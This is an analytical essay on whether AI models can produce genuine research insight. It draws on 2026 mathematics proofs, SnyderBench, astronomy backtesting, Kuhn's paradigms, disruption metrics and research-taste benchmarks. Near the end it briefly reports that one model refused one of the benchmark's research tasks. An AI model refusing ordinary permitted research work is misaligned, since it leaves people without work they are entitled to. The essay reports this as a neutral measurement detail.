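Some mathematicians already see new ideas from AI. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) finds "some tremendous ideas" in them, but he also calls the papers atrociously written, says that some are wrong, and complains that they don't properly credit earlier work. Readers have to dig the ideas out before using them. The new ideas are a change from May, when Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature.

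Other observers still describe the results much as Castelvecchi did. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* sorts them into counterexamples and new applications of existing techniques that specialists did not know or did not think to use. The studies of recombination suggest that the second category would also include a good deal of admired human work.

The Riemann proof shows how difficult sorting can be. It is based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about polynomials. His argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a long chain of existing constructions called theta lifts. Claude proposed how long the chain should be, a choice that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The strategy and the constructions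 already existed, but someone had to see that theta lifts could imitate multiplicity.

In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams thinks the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduced the central inequality to thirteen statements that it did not prove. The Lean version leaves no doubt that the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use ideas from the proof elsewhere needs to understand why it works.

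Calegari's favourite example is Roger Apéry's proof that a number called ζ(3) is irrational. It has inspired him for over 30 years, less for its conclusion than for its hints of a deeper theory that nobody has found. He also warns that solving a problem can lead mathematicians to leave a field. After Daniel Gorenstein announced the classification of finite simple groups in 1983, many mathematicians turned to other subjects, although rich questions remained. So if mathematicians don't reuse a model's proof, they may have lost interest in the field even though the proof contains useful ideas.

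### Proofs as a proxy

Tao argues that mathematicians have long treated solved problems as a stand-in for other things they want. His August essay's list includes new theories and techniques, an understanding of the world, and the next generation of mathematicians. These goals used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually developed a technique, a community formed around it, and students learned it from textbooks.

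In *Math 2.0*, Tao (October 2026) described a shift from scarce proofs to abundant ones. Proofs suit machine learning unusually well because computers can check them, they need no physical experiments, and a large, high-quality literature exists. AI companies have therefore put great effort into them. Tao called models' abilities "extremely jagged", astounding in some directions and inadequate in others, and noted that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive computation. He said that solving problems was a fairly accurate proxy for mathematicians' other goals when proofs were scarce, but has become misaligned with those goals now that proofs are plentiful.

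This bears on premise 3. The mathematician who expects a good theorem-prover to be good at open-ended questions relies on a correlation that held among people, who had to understand a subject to prove anything hard in it. Tao's essay gives a reason to doubt that this correlation holds for AI models, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. AI companies have made proofs a target, so the correlation may be weaker for models, though not necessarily absent.

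Tao also says that after someone finds a proof, others have to verify it, explain it clearly, digest it, and finally build it into the standard theory of the field. He considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable. In a lecture reported in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he said that models owe their success to the mature theories and textbooks this stage produces. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that universities give academic credit for a new and compelling explanation much as they have for a new proof.

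According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, imagines an oracle that can settle any statement but cannot make definitions. This would completely separate finding problems from solving them. A mathematician with such an oracle would "immediately ask" it "a thousand questions", and would presumably spend her time deciding what to ask next. Tsimerman thinks an oracle without creativity is unlikely. In July he predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. He announced the same month that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety.

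The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026), expects human expertise to remain essential for tasks that include identifying promising questions and providing key ideas. Neither forecast can be checked against the 2026 theorems, because people chose the problems. Checking them requires experiments in which models choose the problems.

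### Models that propose their own questions

Political scientists ran one such experiment, called SnyderBench, in November. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models with James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who was one of Hall's advisers.

1. They gave 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste.
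2. Each model wrote 15 proposals for a study of cause and effect in American politics, which produced over 260 usable ones.
3. Human and AI graders saw pairs of proposals, one by a model and one condensed from a highly cited paper by Snyder, without knowing which was which. The human graders were doctoral candidates who did not know his work well.
4. The graders chose the proposal whose design would answer its question more convincingly, and the one that would teach them more about something important if nobody knew the answers yet.

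Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to suggest crude comparisons, such as comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, even though the two groups may differ in many other ways. From January 2026, almost all new models from both companies beat Snyder's published designs. They had begun to look for natural experiments, events that divide similar people or places into groups almost at random. But graders still mostly found the models' questions substantially less valuable than his.

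The comparison favoured the models on research design and Snyder on choice of questions. Many of his papers are decades old, and political scientists now expect stronger evidence of cause and effect than they did then, so his designs are easier to beat. His questions came from highly cited papers, the successes of a long career, while nearly all the models' questions were included. A fairer comparison would let each model discard its weaker questions first, which would also test its judgement.

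The human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better, but this is compatible with the finding that Snyder's were better on average. If each grader independently prefers Snyder's question in 60% of pairs, two graders will agree on 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), barely above the 50% expected by chance. Snyder's questions would still win clearly over several hundred comparisons. This average preference may reflect a real difference in quality or only a shared liking for a certain style of question.

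### Comparing questions with what came next

Researchers can evaluate a question by what its field later does with it, instead of relying on graders' opinions. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tests this approach in astronomy. A system generates questions from papers published before a cutoff date, and nobody may edit the questions afterwards. For each question, a program retrieves the eight most similar later papers. A judge then decides whether those papers answered the question, partly addressed it, raised it again or ignored it. The judge separately decides whether the papers confirmed or refuted the assumption behind the question.

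A refuted assumption counts as a success. In the first trial, one of ten questions challenged a published claim that the atmosphere of a distant planet, HD 209458b, contained unusually little water. Three later analyses showed the claim was wrong.

A larger trial compared sets of 125 questions.

| Source of the questions | Later papers answered it | Later papers refuted its assumption |
|---|---|---|
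| Random topics in fixed templates | 11% | 0% |
| A language model alone | 15% | 0% |
| Systems that first mapped the published evidence | 39% | 13% |

Later papers at least touched on 96% of the language model's questions, compared with 73% of the random ones. The model evidently picked topics that astronomers cared about, and its wording was the closest to that of later papers. But it did little better than random templates at producing specific questions that the field later answered. The results were much better when a program chose the questions from the structure of the evidence and the model only put them into words, so the weakness in this trial was in choosing the questions.

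Mao repeated the comparison with cutoffs from 2010 to 2024. The model's training ended before the last test period began, so it could not have read the answers for that period. But it is also older than the models that proved theorems in the second half of 2026. Models may have become better at choosing questions since then, as they did at designing political studies.

As a test of insight, the method is also biased towards obvious next steps, because astronomers are most likely to answer questions that are popular and that existing telescopes can address. A question 20 years ahead of its time would count as a failure, as Mendel's work on heredity would have in 1880.

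The labels also turned out to depend on opinion. Mao had two people label 90 items independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which they agreed and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The two people scored 0.17. If chance alone produced 40% agreement, that would mean they agreed on about half the items. Advanced models agreed with one another much more, at 0.60, but no model scored above 0.26 against the professional annotator. The models may therefore have shared a way of reading the labels that people did not. The ranking of the question sources held up under three different judges, so the comparison is more reliable than the percentages.

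### Is a good question a matter of opinion?

Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a research question may be a "relational good", something people value because another person made it, though they say they don't know whether this is right. If so, models could not beat Snyder by asking better questions, because there would be no independent standard to meet. Tao's lecture lends the idea some support, since he observes that mathematicians broadly agree on whether a proof is correct but may disagree on which mathematics is interesting or fruitful.

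Graders would also show low agreement if quality were real but hard to see in advance. Mendel's question was as good in 1870 as in 1900, when biologists took notice. Doctoral candidates reading short summaries may be poor judges of a question's value even if experienced researchers are better.

The social explanation is most plausible where a field has no outside measure of success. In AI research, some questions eventually lead to systems that perform better, whatever people first thought of the questions. Whether error falls predictably with computation was a good question by that measure, and it would have been just as good if a model had asked it. Defenders of premise 3 can therefore still claim that models ask worse questions about AI, but they need to support the claim with results, not only readers' preferences. Such results take years. Mao has frozen 200 astronomy questions from four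 sources, dated 17 August 2026, and will score them against papers published from 2027 to 2030.

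## Normal science, revolutionary science and AI

Hall and Myers's experiment used graders to judge questions, and Mao's trial used later papers. Both methods relied on the standards of an established field. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that the deepest changes in science alter those standards. His account is the best support for the strong version of premise 2, that insight takes a different kind of thinking from incremental work, but it is less clear that his account describes the ideas AI research has needed so far.

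### Kuhn's account

Kuhn called a field's shared framework a paradigm. It consists of theories, methods and model solutions that students learn to imitate, and it shapes which questions researchers ask. In *Paradigms All The Way Down*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of chemists who accept that everything consists of atoms, and so first ask what an unknown chemical's molecular structure is. He explains in *Book Review* (2019) that a field without a paradigm has rival schools, each of which may advance while the field as a whole does not.

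Normal science is work within a paradigm. Kuhn compared it to solving puzzles, because researchers assume that a solution exists and know roughly what it will look like. When an observation doesn't fit, they normally keep the paradigm and look for a mistake or a missing detail. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that spot.

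Some anomalies can't be resolved this way. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, or about a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody ever found it. General relativity explained the shift in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory of gravity. Beforehand, no one could tell from the data which of the two anomalies, in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, would require a new theory.

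If important anomalies persist, a field may enter a crisis, in which researchers question basic assumptions and propose competing alternatives. Kuhn thought researchers give up the old framework only when they have a replacement.

The standards for judging theories change along with the theories. Many 17th-century natural philosophers believed that an explanation of gravity had to describe particles pushing on one another. Newton offered no such mechanism, and his critics considered this a serious failure. By the middle of the 18th century most physicists had stopped asking for one. Kuhn concluded that people on opposite sides of a revolution partly talk past each other. He denied that this makes the choice between theories arbitrary. In an essay published in 1977, he listed five values that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. But he thought reasonable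 scientists could weigh them differently.

This is a problem for RLVR because developers have to write the grading program before training starts. That program is much harder to write for a theory than for a proof if accepting the theory would change what counts as a good score.

### Were AI's landmarks revolutions?

The move to deep learning fits Kuhn's account best, but the fit is imperfect because both sides had accepted the ImageNet contest as a fair test. Before 2012, most image recognition researchers chose by hand which features, such as edges and corners, a program should look for, and many preferred learning methods with mathematical guarantees. AlexNet learned its own features, and nobody could fully explain how it used them. It won the 2012 contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years the field had largely abandoned hand-designed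 features and become comfortable with methods that worked for reasons nobody understood.

The transformer looks more like normal science. Its inventors were working on a recognised problem, the slow training of networks such as the LSTM. They used the usual training method and the usual collections of translated text, and most of the design's parts already existed. They also judged the result by the field's existing measure of a good translation, its overlap with human translations. On a standard English-to-German test, the transformer scored 28.4 on this measure, more than two points above the previous best.

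The transformer was more revolutionary in its consequences than in its origins. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers who had built a separate model for each task began to ask what one model could do with instructions and a few examples. This changed which questions seemed worth asking, but it came from a decision to train a far larger model. RLHF changed a standard more directly, since developers began to optimize models for people's preferences as well as for lower prediction error.

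If the transformer was normal science, a model that could do only normal science might still invent something as valuable. Kuhn's distinction therefore supports the argument less than its defenders might hope. Being limited to normal science would keep models from making the next advance only if that advance has to be a revolution, as the move to deep learning arguably was.

### The case that models cannot do it

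Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a well-known case against the idea that AI will revolutionize science in *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI would make a century's worth of discoveries in 5 to 10 years. Wolf expected present trends to produce "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He had been an excellent student who could guess what examiners would ask, and was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks the decisive skill is doubting what one has learned, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun despite nearly everything he had read, so a scaled-up version of a very good student would not be an Einstein.

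Wolf accepts a strong form of premise 1. He estimates that such shifts happen once or twice a year and calls the rest of science mostly noise. He also complains that the hardest AI benchmarks are still exams, made up of questions whose answers somebody already knows.

Some of Wolf's examples are weaker than they look. Einstein did fail an entrance exam for university in Zurich, but he was 16, about two years younger than most applicants, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Wolf also writes that biologists had regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, until Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier saw that it could edit genes. Biologists noticed the unusual DNA sequences in 1987 but did not demonstrate their role in immunity until 2007, and the gene-editing paper followed only five years later.

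The theorems of 2026 do not refute Wolf's main claim, because he discounted such results in advance. He expected AI to find an exceptionally elegant proof soon, but said it would still be a good student's answer to someone else's question. He took the same view of "move 37", a surprising move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in 2016. Fortune (2025) reports that he again called inventing a game like Go the greater challenge. But Wolf also supported his case by saying that models had not created new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and the unit distance proof did create new knowledge this way. His example of an Einstein-level result in mathematics was a connection between unrelated fields that opens a new area of research. The proof connects unrelated fields, but it is too early to know whether it will open a new area.

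Alvin Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (Asimov Press, 2026), traces the problem to training. Developers usually train a model to reduce its prediction error on data whose categories people have already chosen. In the 19th century, the physician William Farr found that London's cholera deaths fell steadily with height above the Thames. He believed the cause was foul air that collected in low places, but the low districts were actually closer to the contaminated river. A model trained on Farr's records might have predicted the next outbreak very well, but the records contained nothing about microbes in the water.

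Comparing accuracy can also fail to identify the better theory. Physicists thought light needed a medium to travel through, which they called the ether, but an 1887 experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign of it. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, which would hide its effects. Einstein's special relativity dropped the ether in 1905. Djajadikerta notes that the two theories initially explained the known data about equally well, and that Einstein's proved better mainly because it led to further results, including the equivalence of mass and energy.

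Developers could reward simplicity as well as accuracy. One formal version, the minimum description length principle, chooses the theory T that minimises

L(T) + L(D | T),

where L(T) is the length of the theory and L(D | T) is the length of the data D once the theory has accounted for what it can. A program called AI Feynman, which also favours simple formulas, rediscovered all 100 equations in a test based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software found 71. But people had already selected the variables, and every equation was already known.

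In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that data compression cannot explain how Einstein arrived at general relativity, because he had so little data to compress. There were also shorter ways to account for Mercury's orbit. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the orbit would make sense if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, and changing one number takes far fewer symbols than a new theory of space and time. Hall's fix later failed to fit the Moon's motion, but astronomers had others, such as a cloud of dust near the Sun.

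Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain an observation. He thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity's consequences from Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of reaching those assumptions. Einstein began by imagining that a falling man would not feel his own weight, so Zahavy recommends giving models something like physical experience through simulations that obey the laws of physics.

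An experiment by the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues supports part of this case. They trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits accurately but did not learn Newton's law of gravity. When they tested what it had learned about force, they got different wrong laws for different solar systems, according to Zhang's (2026) *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Nature*. The result is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning a simple theory. But this model was trained only on orbits and, unlike today's research agents, could not write down an equation and test it.

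### Replies to the case

Scientific revolutions are so rare among human researchers that the lack of one from AI models proves little. UNESCO counted almost nine million full-time researchers in 2018. On Wolf's estimate of one or two shifts a year, an average researcher's chance of causing one in a given year is at most about one in four million. Even great ability and knowledge don't guarantee one. Djajadikerta notes that Henri Poincaré, perhaps the leading mathematician of his time, arrived at much of the mathematics of special relativity but could not bring himself to give up the ether. If a model's failure to make such a leap showed that it had the wrong kind of mind, the same would be true of Poincaré.

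Training on existing text also does not confine a model to repeating it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule that the share of observations occurring exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the facts in a text occur only once, about 20% of further facts from the same source should be absent from the text. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this rule to show that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes state falsehoods. The 2026 paper places discoveries among the same unseen statements. It describes them as lying on a narrow frontier of conjectures, with far more falsehoods beyond it, and proves that the frontier does not fully separate discoveries from errors.

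On this account, models can easily produce new statements, and the hard part is recognising which are true and important. That is a fair reply to the claim that a model can only repeat its training text. It is less convincing about scientific revolutions, because counting statements does not explain where a new concept comes from.

Some systems learn without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and within a day it reached a superhuman level with a highly original style. But chess has a fixed rule for who wins. Djajadikerta argues that science has no such agreed rule for judging paradigms, and that simplicity is not enough to judge them by. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, a positive sphere dotted with electrons, was simple and fitted what physicists knew, but it was wrong.

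Mullainathan takes a middle position. He told *Nature* that the unit distance proof was a real conceptual advance, because the model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions instead of relying on brute force. According to Zhang, Mullainathan also thought the proof combined ideas already in the literature and did not resemble Einstein's leaps.

### A test set before 1915

According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 to test whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a model that could do this to be AGI.

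The cutoff year matters a great deal. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he proposed that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. In 1911 he calculated how far the Sun should bend starlight. A model trained on these papers would start with the problem already framed, and much of the remaining work would be to find the right mathematics. A model with a 1900 cutoff would have to do far more to find the problem itself.

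Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something close to this harder version. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift and descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But Zhang reports that the model failed in most cases and tended to imitate the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

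A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion text fragments published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests testing such models on later inventions, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 account of a general computing machine. Hassabis's test cannot be run on talkie, because its training data extends past the discovery of relativity. The paper reports no attempt at a major discovery.

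They did test whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python programs after seeing some examples. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation, but it is far from a scientific discovery.

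These models are too weak for us to learn much from their failures. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on nearly 60 times as much text as talkie had. Much of the old text also contains scanning errors. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

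Successes would be hard to trust because text from after the cutoff gets into the training data through wrong dates and modern introductions to old books. Talkie, for example, had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to look for such leaks using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Researchers measure how unlikely a model rates each event and ask it questions about the event. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. But a few leaked sentences about curved space could affect the result more than a thousand about elections.

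A convincing test would need a model that reasons about as well as today's best but has learned only from old text. Asking a current model to ignore everything after 1911 would be easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion fragments of text from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text.

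### Measuring disruption

Djajadikerta also fears that if AI makes prediction within current frameworks much easier, researchers across science may become less able to ask new kinds of question. He calls this condition hypernormal science. Checking whether it is happening requires a measure of how often research breaks with the past.

The most widely used measure is the CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. It assumes that after a disruptive paper, later authors cite the paper and stop citing the work it built on. In a common form,

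CD = (n_F − n_B) / (n_F + n_B + n_R),

where n_F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, n_B the number that cite both it and its references, and n_R the number that cite only its references. The result runs from −1 to 1. If the three counts are 60, 20 and 20, the index is 0.4.

James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham scores −0.22, although it gave physicists and chemists a practical way to calculate the behaviour of electrons and contributed to Kohn's Nobel Prize. An important paper can therefore have a low score. A paper may also score high without being revolutionary in Kuhn's sense, if later authors stop citing older work because a convenient new tool has replaced it.

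In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years. The average for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew, so their share fell.

Vincent Holst and colleagues objected in 2024 that missing references had caused much of the trend. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so n_B and n_R are both zero and the index is n_F/n_F = 1, the highest possible score. Such gaps are more common for older papers. Suppose that papers with complete records always average 0.01, and the share with no recorded references falls from 20% to 2%. The overall average then falls from about 0.21 to 0.03, a drop of 86%, with no change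 in science. Holst and colleagues found that most of the decline disappeared when they left these papers out. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remained after they adjusted for the problem. Reference lists have also grown longer, which makes it more likely that a later paper cites at least one of a paper's references. The index is thus poor evidence that revolutions were already becoming rarer before scientists had language models.

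*Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization* (2026) proposes analyzing papers' content instead of their citations. A program represents each document as a point, with similar documents close together, and measures how much the arrangement changes when one concept's documents are removed. In a collection of 2,314 documents, special relativity scored 7.61, six times the next-highest score. But only 62 documents passed the filters that assigned them to a concept, and everyone already considers special relativity a revolution.

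The best evidence so far on AI's effect on science comes from a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, who examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. Djajadikerta suggests that AI draws researchers towards problems with plentiful data, where the current paradigm is most established.

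These results are about how people use AI, so they are weak evidence about what models could discover. The scientists chose the problems, and much of the research used older tools such as image classifiers, which don't propose ideas. Djajadikerta cites a similar finding about online journals, which may have narrowed what researchers read because of how people used them, searching and following links instead of browsing. Productive scientists in popular fields may also have adopted AI sooner, which would explain some of the gap in citations.

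### Whether a new paradigm has to come first

Sceptics can argue from these doubts that today's models cannot find new paradigms, and that building AI that could find them would itself take a new paradigm. People would then have to find that one, and automating normal science would not bring it much closer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, supports the claim that a new paradigm is needed. He answered the question in the title of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so".

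The regress holds only if "paradigm" means the same thing throughout. The case against models concerns revolutions like relativity, but people who say that AI needs a new paradigm often mean a new method, which could be as close to existing work as the transformer was. In that case, models that can do only normal science might help to find it, or even find it themselves.

Alexander replies differently in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), asking how large the missing change would have to be. Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, though not language models, so in his view the change might be about as large as the transformer, introduced in 2017. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. That suggests a change as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

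To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will typically last about T more. In its usual form, the chance that the wait exceeds t years is

T / (T + t).

Setting this to one half gives t = T, so the median wait is nine years for a change like the transformer and 16 for one like deep learning. Setting it to three quarters gives t = T/3, so there is a 25% chance of a change like the transformer within three years and of one like deep learning within about five. Alexander points out that this is about when people who expect language models to reach AGI think they will do so.

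The same formula gives a 10% chance that the next change like the transformer will take more than 81 years. Alexander's list of landmarks has a gap from 1967, when the multilayer perceptron (an early neural network) appeared, to modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years after the perceptron, the rule would have given the same nine-year median, but the actual wait was 34 years. Under the rule, a wait of at least 34 years has about a 21% chance, so this gap doesn't refute it, but the next advance could easily take decades too. Even an advance as large as the transformer might not let AI find paradigms.

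Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and models will increasingly contribute to the research. He also expects a new method to spread quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power.

He also says that the leading companies will not risk pursuing a new paradigm as long as larger language models keep getting better. If the models stop improving, he says, the companies will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress will resume. This assumes that one of those proposals works. If he is right about the companies, much of the growing research workforce is not looking for a new paradigm now, which weakens his reason for expecting one sooner. However, Sutskever,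 LeCun and Silver have left large AI companies to look for one.

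## Measuring research taste in models

Founders who leave a large company to look for a new method rely on research taste, which is judgement about which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing and what results mean. Taste also matters in normal science, because every experiment uses computation that could have gone to a better one. Several groups tried to measure models' taste in 2026 and got conflicting results. The best model beat human experts in one test, but models fell well short of experts in others.

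### The parts of taste

Researchers use taste to choose problems, judge proposed approaches, design experiments and interpret results. Someone can be good at one of these and poor at another, so a test of one is only weak evidence about the others.

*TastyBench* focused on choosing projects. Models read summaries of two papers and predicted which would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but the test's creators suspected that citations were a flawed measure of taste.

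Later tests use other standards. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs and interprets experiments on a problem people have set. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can pick the better of two research proposals. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' proposals with the papers that people later published. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models ordinary work from Epoch AI, including planning research projects.

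| Test | Parts of taste | Who chose the problem | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Designing and interpreting experiments | The test's designers | A measured score |
| TASTE | Judging proposals | The test's designers | Agreement with researchers |
| IdeaTaste | Choosing problems and planning how to tackle them | The model, within a given field | Similarity to later papers |
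| Epoch AI's work tasks | Planning projects, designing and interpreting experiments | Epoch AI's staff, often in broad terms | The standard for employees |

### Taste as saved computation

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks based on AI research, each with a fixed goal and a program that scores the result. They keep the tasks secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training, but they published a similar, unused one. Its goal is to train a small language model that predicts text well in nine languages. The researcher selects 500 million fragments of training text from about 5 billion fragments of raw web pages, which include menus, spam and machine translations. Each language counts equally in the score, although the collection contains over 100 times as much Chinese as Zulu. To do well, the researcher has to find out which pages are useful and how often to repeat the little Zulu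 text there is.

Each attempt works as follows.

1. The model under test describes an experiment in words. It cannot write or run the code.
2. A coding agent, the same one in every attempt, carries out the experiment on a single GPU and reports the results, including a score on practice data.
3. The model reads the report and describes the next experiment. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed.
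4. The model chooses its final submission, and a program scores it on hidden data.

Every model uses the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, so a model cannot win by being a better programmer. This setup does not seem to hold models back, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it played both roles.

Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limits, and without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then measured taste as saved computation:

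compute multiplier = (GPU hours the expert needed to reach a score) / (GPU hours the model needed to reach it).

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker attempt's final score and counts that attempt as taking the full 40 hours. A model that reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours gets 40/20, or 2. A model that finishes with the score the expert had reached after 3 hours gets 3/40, or about 0.08. The average over tasks is a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 1/4 on another average to 1.

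Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. GPT-4 scored 0.03, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's results on them often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes its score. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts', so it would probably do better in a comparison at equal cost.

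### Fast and slow trends in the same data

Before December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. But the quality of models' final submissions relative to the expert baseline has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break in the trend.

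The difference may come partly from how the two measures are related. Suppose that each doubling of computation adds 0.1 to a submission's score, on a scale where the expert baseline is 1. A model that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 has then gained as much as it would from 4 times the computation, and one that improves from 0.5 to 1 has gained as much as it would from 32 times. The score doubles in both cases, which takes 14.6 months on the measured trend, but the compute multiplier would double about every seven months in the first case and every three in the second. The computation saved can therefore grow at an accelerating rate while the score keeps doubling at a steady one. The savings would be real, but they wouldn't show that models had begun to learn research skills faster.

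Forecasts of AI progress depend on which trend is more relevant. In the AI Futures Project's model, taste determines how much progress each experiment produces, so once AI has automated coding, the speed of progress depends heavily on how fast taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into this model and assumed that problem choice improves equally fast. The share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress faster and faster rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

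They also tried their estimate in an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people, AI progress sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham's team considers plausible for the effect of better researchers. If human insight is still needed and a third of research spending goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call both calculations naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

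### Taste or optimisation?

One objection to this measure is that it rewards skill at improving a given number, which sceptics already expect models to have. Jaffe and Sherburn largely concede this, saying that progress on their tasks has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization" and may slow if further gains need new ideas.

A model classified 540 submissions by how new their ideas were, searching the web to check the literature. Some submissions only tuned a known method, some combined published components, and some changed a component's structure. The best attempts combined or changed components more often than the others did. None of the 540 submissions contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

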